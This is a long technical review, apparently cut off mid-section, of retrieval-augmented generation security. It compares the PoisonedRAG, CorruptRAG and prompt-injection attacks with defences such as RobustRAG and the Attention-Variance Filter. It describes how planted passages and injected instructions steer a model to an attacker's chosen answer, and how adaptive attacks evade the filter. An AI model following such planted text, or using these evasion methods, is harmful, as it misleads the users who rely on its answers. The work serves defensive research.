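# Attention-based outlier removal and semantic conflict checking as defences for retrieval-augmented language models

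## How a planted passage changes an answer, and what a filter can observe

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents that the system fetches when a user asks a question, as well as what the model learned in training. This helps the model answer questions about events after its training ended and makes it less likely to invent an answer. Search products such as Google's AI Overviews, Bing and Perplexity use RAG. However, anyone who can get a page into the collection that the system searches may be able to change what it tells other people. Two families of defence try to catch such a page after the system has fetched it. One looks for passages that draw an abnormal share of the model's attention, and the other for passages that contradict the rest of the evidence.

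The method has two steps, which Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, set out formally. In the retrieval step, an encoder turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning, and does the same for every passage in the corpus. The retriever compares the vectors and keeps the k passages most similar to the question. These k passages, usually 5 or 10, are the retrieved set. In the generation step, the system joins an instruction, the passages and the question into one long text, and the language model writes its answer from that:

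answer = LLM(instruction ⊕ passage 1 ⊕ … ⊕ passage k ⊕ question)

where ⊕ means joining end to end. In this basic form, nothing in the joined text tells the model that one passage deserves more trust than another.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família, Barcelona's unfinished basilica, are complete. The test's answer key gives 5. An attacker who wants the system to say 3, the target answer, plants a passage stating that 3 of the 6 planned central towers are complete. The passage reads like ordinary journalism, except that it says the same thing twice. With this poisoned passage in the retrieved set, Meta's Llama 2 model answered 3.

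### Two standard attacks

Most attackers start with the corpus, because it is the part of the system that outsiders can write to. In 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the attacker acts first on the corpus. Only 4 of the survey's 56 defence papers are about protecting the corpus itself. Security therefore depends largely on what a system can do after a bad passage has entered the corpus.

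Nearly every defence has to face the attack introduced in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). They reasoned that a planted text must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to pick it, and must then lead the model to the target answer. They built each text from two parts, one for each requirement, and had a language model write the false supporting statement. In their basic version, the attacker needs no access to the retriever, the language model or the existing corpus. On whether outsiders could plant such text, Zou, Geng and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

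Prompt injection, the other standard test, puts an instruction inside a passage. The injected passage instructs the model to output 3 when someone asks the question about the towers, whereas PoisonedRAG supplies false evidence. The attack exploits the fact that language models tend to follow instructions anywhere in their input. It looks much cruder to a human reader than a false news item, but it often works better.

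Tests differ in how the poisoned passage reaches the model, which strongly affects the results. Zou and colleagues put five texts per question into the corpus and let the retriever find them. Their retriever also returned five passages, and on one standard set of questions about 96% of the passages it returned were poisoned. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced the *CorruptRAG* attacks, which also go through the corpus but allow the attacker only one text per question. Choudhary and colleagues insert one poisoned passage directly into a retrieved set of ten. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, also insert poison directly, and they let the attacker choose its rank. Direct placement favours the attacker by assuming that retrieval succeeds, but it also helps the defender by fixing the number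 of poisoned passages at a small minority.

### How the tests keep score

The corruption fraction ε is the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned, or the share that a defence assumes may be poisoned. With k = 10 retrieved passages and ε = 0.1, the attacker controls one passage. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's target answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the same share under attack.

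Evaluating a defence requires the attack success rate (ASR) and the system's accuracy both with and without the attack. When Choudhary and colleagues ran prompt injection against an undefended Llama 2 on questions about current events, accuracy fell from 61% to 5.8%, and the ASR was 88.2%. The remaining 6% of responses under attack were refusals or other wrong answers. The ASR is not enough on its own because a useless defence that made the system refuse every question would reduce it to zero.

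The questions mostly come from four public collections:

- Natural Questions (NQ) holds general factual questions, which Zou and colleagues pair with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia texts.
- HotpotQA has questions whose answers require combining facts from more than one passage. Its corpus holds 5.2 million Wikipedia texts.
- MS-MARCO draws on 8.8 million texts from web documents collected through Microsoft's Bing.
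- RealtimeQA covers current events, and is the source of the Sagrada Família question. Xiang and colleagues fetch its passages with Google Search, and use a multiple-choice version as well.

Experiments typically use about 100 questions from each, so a gap of two or three points between methods amounts to two or three questions.

The results for PoisonedRAG on NQ show how much the score depends on the experimental set-up. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack with a newer model in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The two teams that directly place a single passage also ran PoisonedRAG.

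| Test (PoisonedRAG on NQ, no defence) | Model | Poison in the retrieved set | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PaLM 2 | nearly all of 5 | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | nearly all of 5 | 62% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 of 10 | 37% |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 of 10 | 9.2% |

The last two rows use the same model, corruption fraction and source of passages, but their results differ by a factor of four. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking headline success rates from different papers because the targets, budgets and metrics vary. A defence is best compared with the undefended system in the same experiment.

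Adding correct text to the corpus can also make an attack less successful. Zhang and colleagues enlarged the NQ corpus with passages that give the right answer, and the ASR of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% without any filter, then to 3% when they added more. The poisoned passages had more competition, both for a place among the five retrieved passages and for influence on the answer.

### Two earlier defences

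An obvious way to look for planted text is to look for strange text. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a piece of writing. For a text of n tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it) )

so that predictable prose scores low and gibberish scores high. A perplexity filter removes passages that score too high. This works against attacks that search for odd character strings. It has little to hold on to when a language model wrote the poison, because such a model produces precisely the kind of wording that another model finds likely. The sentence about three completed towers is no stranger than a sentence about five.

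Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold strict enough to catch most of their planted texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Their calculation is in some doubt because the scoring model they name is a tokenizer, which only splits text into tokens. Later tests still support their conclusion. On NQ, Zhang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter lowered the ASR of PoisonedRAG from 62% to 60% and left that of prompt injection at 94%.

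Choudhary and colleagues got more mixed results from a cruder version, which always deletes the single most surprising passage. It cut the ASR for Mistral-7B from 24.6% to 3.6% against prompt injection on NQ, but did not help the same model against PoisonedRAG on RealtimeQA, where the ASR went from 23.4% to 25%. Prompt injection is easier to filter out than fluent false evidence because an instruction addressed to a machine is unusual prose for a web page, and deleting one passage is enough when the set contains only one such instruction.

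RobustRAG, the system of Xiang and colleagues, does not try to identify the bad passage at all. It limits what any one passage can do. In its keyword version:

1. The language model answers the question from each passage separately, and says "I don't know" if the passage is of no help.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A keyword counts once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
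3. It discards every keyword whose count falls below a threshold μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers the team set α = 0.2 and β = 3.
4. The model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage.

Suppose five of the ten passages about the basilica yield "5", the planted one yields "3", and four don't help. Then n = 6 and the threshold is 1.2. The filter keeps "5", which has a count of five, and removes "3", which has a count of one. Repetition within the planted passage does not help it. But if only four honest passages had been useful, n would be 5 and the threshold exactly 1, and "3" would have reached the final step alongside "5". The filter therefore depends on having enough honest passages that repeat the right answer.

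Unlike the other defences, RobustRAG offers a guarantee. For a given question, Xiang and colleagues can check whether the final answer is correct for every keyword set that an attacker with one passage could cause. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, it was correct in every case for 38% of RealtimeQA questions and 26% of NQ questions, whatever the attacker writes. Against the actual PoisonedRAG texts, robust accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72%, well above this worst case, and the ASR fell from 80% to 15%. The guarantee covers fewer questions as the number of poisoned passages grows, and none when five of the ten are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a limit of the problem itself, because even a human reader could not find the truth from the passages alone if useful honest passages did not outnumber malicious ones.

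Choudhary and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that RobustRAG needs k times as much computation as ordinary RAG. This is right as a count of model calls (ten passages need ten calls, plus one for the final answer), but it overstates the delay. Each call reads only one passage, and Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times those of the undefended system across both versions of RobustRAG. The second objection is that isolation must fail when an answer requires combining passages, as in HotpotQA, because no single passage is enough. The reasoning is sound, but their own figures don't fit it well. On HotpotQA without an attack, the keyword method scored 59% with Mistral-7B, against 51% for the undefended system. This may be partly because RobustRAG, in their account, falls back on the question alone when no passage yields an answer, so the model relies on its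 parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

### Attention and contradiction

A defence that keeps the passages together needs another way to identify a suspicious one. It could examine how each passage relates to the answer or to the other passages, neither of which perplexity measures.

The first comes from inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. To compute each new token, the model assigns a weight to every token it can already see, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In the standard design, the attention weight of token i on token j is

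a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(s(i, m))

where s is a learned score of how well the two tokens match, and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can see. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Attention is therefore a fixed budget, and what one passage gains the rest of the input loses. A model computes many such sets of weights in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the process in layer after layer. The smaller Llama 2 model has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 weights for each pair of tokens. Choudhary and colleagues average them all, then add up how much attention the tokens of the answer pay to the tokens of each passage. In the Sagrada Família case, a few tokens in the planted passage, among them "3", "of" and "6", drew more attention than many of the honest passages did in total.

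The second candidate is the meaning of the passages. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "Five of the six towers are complete" entails "more than four towers are complete", contradicts "exactly three towers are complete", and is neutral towards "the basilica is in Barcelona". Models trained on large sets of labelled pairs usually output a probability for each of the three labels. A defence can run such a model on every pair of retrieved passages and look for passages that contradict the rest.

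The two families of defence rest on different hypotheses. The Attention-Variance Filter of Choudhary and colleagues is based on the hypothesis that a passage must draw an unusual share of the attention if it controls the answer while most of the retrieved passages support a different one. Conflict checking is based on the hypothesis that a false passage must contradict true ones, so mapping the contradictions, as ReliabilityRAG does with a graph, will expose it.

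Both hypotheses depend on having honest passages for comparison. For their filter, Choudhary and colleagues explicitly assume that poison makes up less than half of the retrieved set, that the honest passages agree, and that at least two of them support the right answer. If only one honest passage contains the answer, that passage may look like the outlier. Zhang and colleagues found that for most questions in the original NQ corpus, only one of the top five retrieved passages was correct. Google Search may well return more correct passages, but a defence tuned on well-covered questions could do worse on obscure ones.

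Another difficulty for the contradiction hypothesis is that a planted passage can support a false answer without contradicting the honest passages. In the Sagrada Família example, the honest passage that drew the most attention reports that work has *started* on five of the six central towers, while the planted passage says that three are *complete*. Both can be true, so a careful NLI model should label the pair neutral. Similarly, the sample text that Zou and colleagues use to illustrate PoisonedRAG supports the false answer that Tim Cook runs OpenAI by describing a change of leadership in 2024, and an older article that names the previous chief executive does not contradict it. Xu and colleagues see a general mismatch between recent attacks, which produce fluent text that fits its surroundings, and many defences that act during or after retrieval, which still rely on poison standing out.

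## The Attention-Variance Filter: removing the passage that draws the most attention

The Attention-Variance Filter deletes a retrieved passage when that passage receives an unusually large share of the model's attention. It does not check whether a passage is true or well written, so it can remove planted text even when that text is fluent. Choudhary and colleagues first posted the method in June 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

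### A game that defines stealth

Choudhary and colleagues define a stealthy attack using a cryptography-style game with an attacker, a defender and a neutral arbiter. Each game has a fixed RAG system and corruption fraction ε.

1. The arbiter draws a question and a target answer.
2. The arbiter retrieves the honest set of k passages. The attacker, who knows the whole system and its corpus, adds up to εk poisoned passages, and the arbiter retrieves again to get a corrupted set.
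3. The arbiter hands the defender the question and both sets, in random order.
4. The defender guesses which set is corrupted.

A defender who guesses blindly is right half the time. The defender's advantage is the distance from that:

advantage = | Pr(correct guess) − 1/2 |

A defender's advantage runs from 0 to 0.5. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a feasible amount of computing has an advantage above τ, and perfectly stealthy if τ is zero. One defender that wins often therefore proves that an attack is not stealthy, but a defender that loses proves little, because a better one may exist.

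Their own defender measures how unevenly the model spreads its attention over each set and picks the more uneven one as corrupted. Across four open models, three question sets and two attacks (PoisonedRAG and prompt injection), it identified the corrupted set in 78% of cases, an advantage of 0.28 over guessing. Accuracy averaged about 84% on the two versions of RealtimeQA but only 68% on NQ. The test counted only attacks that had succeeded against the undefended system, so some results rest on few cases. PoisonedRAG succeeded on only about 9% of NQ questions with Mistral-7B, so the NQ scores for that attack, which range from 41% to 79%, are uncertain.

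The game is also easier than a filter's job. In the game, the defender knows that exactly one of two sets is corrupted and can compare them. A working filter has a single set, usually a clean one, and must decide whether anything is wrong with it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) show how much these two abilities can differ. They rebuilt a different published filter and deleted one telltale cue from the poisoned passages. The filter's AUC for ranking poisoned text above clean text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.95 to 0.76, but the share of poison it missed at its working threshold rose from 19% to 76%.

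### The attention score

Both the defender in the game and the filter use the Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS). The calculation begins by averaging the attention weights a(i, j) over all L layers and H heads of the model, where i is a token of the answer and j a token of the input:

A(i, j) = (1 / LH) Σ a(i, j), summed over layers and heads

The score of a passage z adds up the attention that the whole answer pays to the most attended tokens of that passage, and the NPAS expresses this as a percentage of the total for the retrieved set:

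Score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j), with j running over the top α tokens of z

NPAS(z) = 100 × Score(z) / (sum of the scores of all retrieved passages)

Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and α = ∞, which counts every token. A small α makes sense if a few words carry the signal, which they found to be true in successful attacks. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the most attended token of a poisoned passage drew on average about five times as much attention as that of an unpoisoned one. The most attended tokens in poisoned passages are typically words from the target answer. On NQ the ratio was only 2.6, because the top tokens of unpoisoned passages drew more attention.

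Dividing by the total makes scores comparable between questions, so one threshold can be used for all of them. It also discards the attention from the answer to the instruction, the question and the answer itself. If the model answers mostly from parametric knowledge and hardly uses the passages, the little attention they receive is still scaled up to 100%, and an uneven split may not be meaningful.

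A small α also limits the effect of passage length. With α = ∞, a long passage collects more attention than a short one simply because it has more tokens. The PoisonedRAG passages in these tests contained their text twice and averaged 370 to 390 characters, against about 190 for the honest passages. Choudhary and colleagues maintain that length does not explain their results. The prompt-injection results support this claim, since those passages were no longer than honest ones and the defender usually found them anyway. The claim is weaker for PoisonedRAG, where counting every token instead of the top five improved the defender's guesses in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. The same change made the guesses worse in 9 of 12 combinations for prompt injection. One would expect this pattern if length helps the defender find the PoisonedRAG passages. But the repeated text also contains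 extra copies of the target answer, which a count of five tokens would partly miss, so length need not be the whole explanation.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *When Context Bites* after dividing each passage's attention by its number of tokens to correct for length. When they replaced two of five clean passages with PoisonedRAG texts, Llama 3.1 still concentrated its attention on the planted ones. A simple classifier trained on such measurements separated poisoned from clean runs with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.93 on three sets of multi-step questions. It remained accurate when the attack failed to change the answer, although it did better when the attack worked. Unlike the Attention-Variance Filter, the classifier learned from labelled examples of poisoned runs.

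### The algorithm and its threshold

The filter's inputs are the question, the k retrieved passages, the model, an assumed corruption fraction ε and a threshold δ.

1. Sort the passages by the attention they draw.
2. Run the model on the sorted passages and compute each passage's NPAS.
3. Compute the variance of the scores, σ² = (1/n) Σ (NPAS(z) − 100/n)², where n is the number of passages still in the set.
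4. If σ² is at most δ, stop and keep everything that remains.
5. Otherwise delete the passage with the highest NPAS. If only (1 − ε)k passages remain, stop. If more remain, go back to step 2 and score them afresh.

The system then answers the question from the passages that are left.

The sorting corrects for models' tendency to give more attention to passages near the end of their input. Without it, a planted passage near the beginning might draw no more attention than a legitimate one near the end. Rescoring is necessary because the total attention is fixed. When a passage is removed, its share goes to the others, and a second planted passage may then stand out.

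Choudhary and colleagues set δ by running Llama 2 on clean RealtimeQA sets with α = ∞ and computing the variance for each set. They took the mean plus one standard deviation, 26.2, and used it for every model, question set and choice of α. They deliberately accepted some needless deletions to miss fewer poisoned passages.

A variance of 26.2 is hard to picture, but it translates into shares of attention. Suppose that k = 10, that m passages draw p percent of the attention each, and that the other passages share the rest equally. The mean is 10%, and the variance comes to m(p − 10)² / (10 − m). It reaches 26.2 when

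p = 10 + √(26.2 × (10 − m) / m)

| Passages drawing extra attention (m) | Share of each at the threshold | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |
| 5 | 15% | 76% |

A single passage must draw about two and a half times an equal share of the attention before the filter acts. Two planted passages can draw almost 40% of the attention between them and stay below the threshold if they split it evenly. In practice, clean passages also draw unequal attention, which adds to the variance, so somewhat smaller shares are enough to trigger the filter. For the same reason, a set with no planted passages can exceed the threshold.

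In the example of the basilica's towers, suppose that the planted passage draws 34% of the attention and each of the nine honest passages draws 7.3%. The variance is 64, and the filter deletes the planted passage. With ε = 0.1, it then stops because it must keep at least nine passages. The main experiments all use this setting, so in them the filter never deleted more than one passage per question and never used the rescoring step.

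This cap limits the damage from false alarms, but it also means that the filter can delete only one passage. If it deletes an honest passage from a poisoned set, the poisoned passage stays and competes with one fewer honest passage. If the set holds two poisoned passages, at least one will remain. Raising ε allows more deletions but risks losing more honest evidence, and the defender can't know the right value in advance.

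The threshold δ also depends on how many passages the system retrieves. With five passages instead of ten, an even share of attention doubles from 10% to 20%, and the same relative unevenness gives four times the variance. A system that retrieves five passages would need a new estimate of δ.

### Results against existing attacks

Choudhary and colleagues placed the poisoned passage at a random position among the ten and tested five models: Mistral-7B, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. Outsiders can't read the attention weights of GPT-4o, a closed model, so Mistral-7B scored the passages and GPT-4o answered from those that remained after filtering. Besides PoisonedRAG and prompt injection, they tried CorruptRAG and two further attacks that plant false statements, Paradox and Misinformation Attack. Most results are means over five random seeds, with standard deviations of up to 3.8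 points for robust accuracy and 3.6 for the ASR.

The filter deleted the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded against undefended Mistral-7B or Llama 2. The reported results average about 94% for prompt injection and 78% for PoisonedRAG. The lowest was 47%, for PoisonedRAG against Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with α = 5. A poisoned passage can draw the most attention in its set even when attention is just as uneven across the corresponding clean set. For prompt injection on NQ with Mistral-7B and α = ∞, the defender in the game did no better than chance, at 48%, yet the filter deleted the injected passage 83% of the time.

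The next table compares the filter with the keyword version of RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and keeps only the words that appear in enough of the answers. Each figure is an average over three models (Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o) and two attacks (PoisonedRAG and prompt injection). The filter's figures are also averaged over the three values of α. All the passages came from Google Search.

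| Question set | No defence: robust accuracy / ASR | RobustRAG (keyword) | Attention-Variance Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 53.6% / 32.7% | 57.4% / 5.4% | 67.1% / 9.8% |
| RealtimeQA | 45.6% / 35.9% | 56.8% / 5.2% | 59.9% / 6.2% |
| NQ | 42.7% / 25.2% | 53.7% / 1.4% | 53.6% / 5.0% |

The filter removes most of the attacks' effect and recovers much of the lost accuracy. Its accuracy is much higher than RobustRAG's only on multiple-choice questions. The two have the same accuracy on NQ, and fewer attacks succeed against RobustRAG on all three sets. The paper's headline figure of up to about 20% higher accuracy than earlier defences comes from the best cases. In the 30 comparisons that Choudhary and colleagues count across all five models, RobustRAG had the lower robust accuracy in 17 and the lower attack success rate in 23.

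RobustRAG did relatively well with GPT-4o, with higher robust accuracy than the α = ∞ filter in five of six comparisons. This may be because GPT-4o is better at reading single passages, or because Mistral-7B's attention imperfectly predicts what will mislead GPT-4o.

When an attack is already weak, the filter can reduce robust accuracy by more than it reduces the attack's success rate. PoisonedRAG succeeded on only 5.8% of NQ questions against undefended Llama 2. The filter with α = ∞ reduced this to 3.6%, but robust accuracy fell from 56.8% to 51.8%.

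The filter was less effective against CorruptRAG, the attack designed around a single planted text. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, the ASR fell from 63.4% to 15.4% with α = 5, but only to 38.8% with α = ∞. On the multiple-choice version, α = ∞ worked better, reducing the ASR from 51.8% to 18.8%, compared with 39.8% for α = 5. A defender has to choose α before knowing which case applies, so the better figure in each pair overstates the protection to expect.

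With GPT-4o on NQ, the ASR of CorruptRAG rose from 2.4% to 6% when the filter was on with α = 5. The difference is only three or four questions and could be noise, but a defence can do this kind of harm. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with and without poison and with and without a defence. They found that existing defences prevent some target answers but introduce others; a plain ASR measures only the net result.

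The threshold was tuned on short search snippets with one value of α, and it looks too lax for Wikipedia passages with α = ∞ and too strict with α = 5. Undefended systems fared much worse on Wikipedia passages, with ASRs as high as 90.2%, and the filter reduced the average to about 15%. But for prompt injection against Llama 2, the filter with α = ∞ left ASRs of 44.0% on HotpotQA and 45.6% on NQ, compared with 10.4% and 6.2% for α = 10. The α = ∞ filter also left the clean accuracy of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 unchanged on both question sets, which suggests that it rarely or never removed anything from a clean Wikipedia set. With α = 5, the same two models lost 9 to 16 points of clean accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues write that the threshold carries over well to all settings and report an average loss of 4 to 6 points for Wikipedia, which is correct but combines settings with almost no loss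 and settings with a serious one.

### How much of this takes attention weights?

Some of the protection may come from how directly a planted passage answers the question. Choudhary and colleagues tested a rule that uses no attention weights from the answering model. A separate relevance model, ColBERTv2, ranks the passages by how well they match the question, and the system always deletes the top one, which such a ranking is normally used to keep.

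Averaged over Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4o and the three question sets with Google passages, the relevance rule left an ASR of 7.1% for PoisonedRAG, compared with 6.8% for the attention filter with α = ∞. The relevance rule did better against prompt injection (4.2% compared with 7.8%) because the injected instruction repeats the question word for word. The attention filter did much better against Paradox (3.7% compared with 11.1%). Judged by ASR alone, attention therefore helps against Paradox but adds little or nothing against the other two attacks. However, the relevance rule also removes the best-matching passage from every clean set, whereas the attention filter leaves most clean sets unchanged.

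Warning the model in the prompt that some passages may be misleading hardly helped. On RealtimeQA with Llama 2, the attack success rate for prompt injection was 89.6% with the warning and 88.2% without it.

The filter can also run before another defence. When it screened the passages for RobustRAG, the average ASR fell to 1.2%, lower than with either method alone. But accuracy stayed near RobustRAG's level. For Mistral-7B under prompt injection on multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 58% with the combination and 79% with the filter alone. An operator who cares most about keeping out target answers might accept the lower accuracy.

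### False alarms

On clean sets, the filter with α = ∞ deleted a passage for 24% of questions on average. The rate was about 10% on multiple-choice RealtimeQA, 25% on the ordinary version, and 36% on NQ with both Mistral-7B and Llama 2. If the variances were normally distributed, a threshold one standard deviation above the mean would flag about 16% of clean sets. It flagged 24% on RealtimeQA with Llama 2, the combination used to set the threshold.

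The paper deserves credit for reporting these figures. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found that 12 give no false-positive rate for the setting the defence actually uses.

Choudhary and colleagues consider the rate tolerable because losing one honest passage out of ten rarely changes the answer. The NQ results mostly support this. With Mistral-7B, the filter deleted a passage for 36% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 62% to 58%. Deletions were rarer but more harmful on multiple-choice questions, where 11% of questions lost a passage and accuracy fell from 81% to 76%. Some of these losses may come from the new order of the passages rather than the deletions.

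Across the three question sets with Google passages, the filter lowers accuracy on clean questions by an average of 5 to 6 points and raises it on attacked questions by 11 to 14 points. On each set, it therefore raises overall accuracy only if roughly 30% or more of all questions are under attack. Few systems can expect attacks on that scale, so the case for the filter must be that a false answer chosen by an attacker is worse than an ordinary mistake. That is plausible for medical or financial questions, but less so for trivia.

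### Four assumptions

The filter assumes that only a minority of the passages are poisoned, that several honest passages support the right answer, that the defender can read attention weights, and that the attacker wants a particular answer.

If all the retrieved passages are poisoned and say the same thing, they should share the attention fairly evenly, so the variance stays low and the filter deletes nothing. This is close to the original PoisonedRAG experiment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, work in that setting and look for the same influential words recurring in several passages instead of a single outlier. Their detector flagged 13% of ordinary clean sets, and 39% of a small group of clean sets in which at least three passages supported the right answer. The detector treats agreement as suspicious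 and the Attention-Variance Filter treats it as reassuring, but neither can tell from the pattern alone whether the majority is poisoned.

The filter weakens gradually between these extremes. When four in ten passages were poisoned and ε was set to match, 32.7% of PoisonedRAG attacks still succeeded on the multiple-choice questions.

The assumption that several passages support the answer often fails. Many questions lack even the single correct passage that Zhang and colleagues usually found for NQ. According to *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024), none of the top five Wikipedia passages contained the answer for 32% of NQ questions, and the share was between 24% and 35% on three other question sets. In medicine, experts who checked the top 16 passages for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) found nothing relevant for 31% of queries. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined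 questions about long visual documents, each question with 15 candidate pieces of evidence. Only 102 of 196 questions had a fact that two or more candidates supported.

Suppose only one benign passage says that five towers are complete. Without an attack, the model takes the "5" from that passage, which may well draw more than a quarter of the attention. If it does, the filter deletes the only evidence for the right answer, and the model has to fall back on parametric knowledge or decline to answer.

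Suppose an attacker then plants a passage that gives the answer as three. If the model answers "3", the planted passage probably draws the most attention, and the filter deletes it as intended. If the model answers "5", the attack has already failed, but the honest passage may now draw the most attention. Deleting it leaves only the planted passage to answer the question, and the system's final answer may change from "5" to "3". If the two passages each draw just under 20% of the attention, the filter keeps both.

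The paper's experiments don't sort questions by how many honest passages contain the answer, so we don't know how often these outcomes occur. The high false-alarm rate on NQ, where honest top tokens also drew more attention, is consistent with the filter often deleting lone honest passages. But Ren and colleagues found that planted text attracts extra attention even when the attack fails, which should make the filter less likely to turn a failed attack into a successful one.

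The filter needs attention weights, so anyone who can reach a model only through a commercial interface must use a second model to do the scoring. The results with GPT-4o show that this can work. On RealtimeQA, the ASR for prompt injection fell from 33.4% to 7.0% with α = ∞. However, the planted passage has to affect the scoring model in much the same way as the model that answers. If the passage misleads GPT-4o but has no effect on Mistral-7B, Mistral's attention may show nothing unusual. The filter also requires extra computation. With ε = 0.1, the algorithm needs at least one run to sort the passages, one to score them and one to produce the answer, which is still fewer than the eleven calls of RobustRAG.

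Some attacks aim to make the system refuse rather than give a particular answer, and others might aim to slant a long answer slightly. The filter works because the words of the target answer draw attention when they appear in both the planted passage and the response, but a refusal may share no words with the passage that caused it. All the tests use short factual questions, so they provide little evidence about summaries or reports, where one good source may properly receive most of the attention.

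### Attackers who know about the filter

Choudhary and colleagues also attacked their own filter, with full access to the model, the question and the honest passages. They used Mistral-7B and Llama 2 and took 20 questions from each set, favouring those on which earlier attacks had worked against the undefended system. The ASR ranged from 10% to 35%, or two to seven of the 20 questions, with a mean of 22%. Against the same two models, ordinary PoisonedRAG texts got past the α = ∞ filter on 4% to 13% of questions. The adaptive figures are not directly comparable with these, because the 20 questions were easier targets than most.

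The attack took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question on a high-end graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as PoisonedRAG. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that evasion succeeds only sometimes and requires heavy computation, so effective attacks that need little computation remain detectable.

This is a fair description of their own experiment, and the computing time would matter to someone who wanted to poison thousands of questions. But five hours on one processor is not long for an attacker who cares about a single question, such as whether a company is solvent or a drug is safe. The planted passage can then mislead everyone who asks, for as long as it stays in the corpus and the other retrieved passages remain much the same. The need for access is probably the stronger protection, because outsiders seldom know which model a service runs or which other passages it will retrieve.

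Later work casts more doubt on the argument that evading the filter takes too long. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports an ASR of 72.3% on NQ with the Attention-Variance Filter switched on, using two planted passages among ten and no more than 25 trial queries per question. *Eyes-on-Me* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that text can steer a model's attention. Its method carries over to new topics with almost no extra computation, although it draws attention towards planted text rather than away from it. The five hours are best read as the time one early method needed, and the fastest way past the filter may take far less.

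## Does attention show which passage caused the answer?

The Attention-Variance Filter assumes that a passage's share of the attention shows how much it influenced the answer. Researchers were already arguing about this assumption in 2019, and have since tested it more directly using systems that trace a finished answer back to its sources.

### An older dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts, answer questions and compare sentences. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

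They also deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the prediction changed. They compared the ranking of words by this change with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their datasets, and was about 0.3 for film reviews. They then searched for alternative attention weights that left the prediction unchanged, and often found them. For one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative ones on "was", but the model was equally sure that the review was negative.

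In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but disputed the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the model alone, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the resulting weights were less extreme and usually less useful. When they gave the weights to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for detecting diabetes from hospital records was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights.

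They also argued that attention can provide one of several possible explanations. But they agreed that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account of why a model made its prediction.

Both papers drew their conclusions mainly from recurrent networks, an older design in which the model's representation of each word already contains information about the words around it. Attention weight on a word is therefore partly weight on its neighbours. Transformers also mix information between words, over many layers, so the concern still applies. However, a filter only needs the passage with the most attention to be the one the answer depends on, which is a much weaker requirement than a correct ranking of every word. Jain and Wallace allow that attention may agree well with other measures for the few most important words, even when the full rankings differ.

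### Removing a passage

A more direct test is to remove a passage and see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define influence this way. For one passage z and an answer Y, it is

influence(z) = log P(Y | all passages) − log P(Y | all passages except z)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer.

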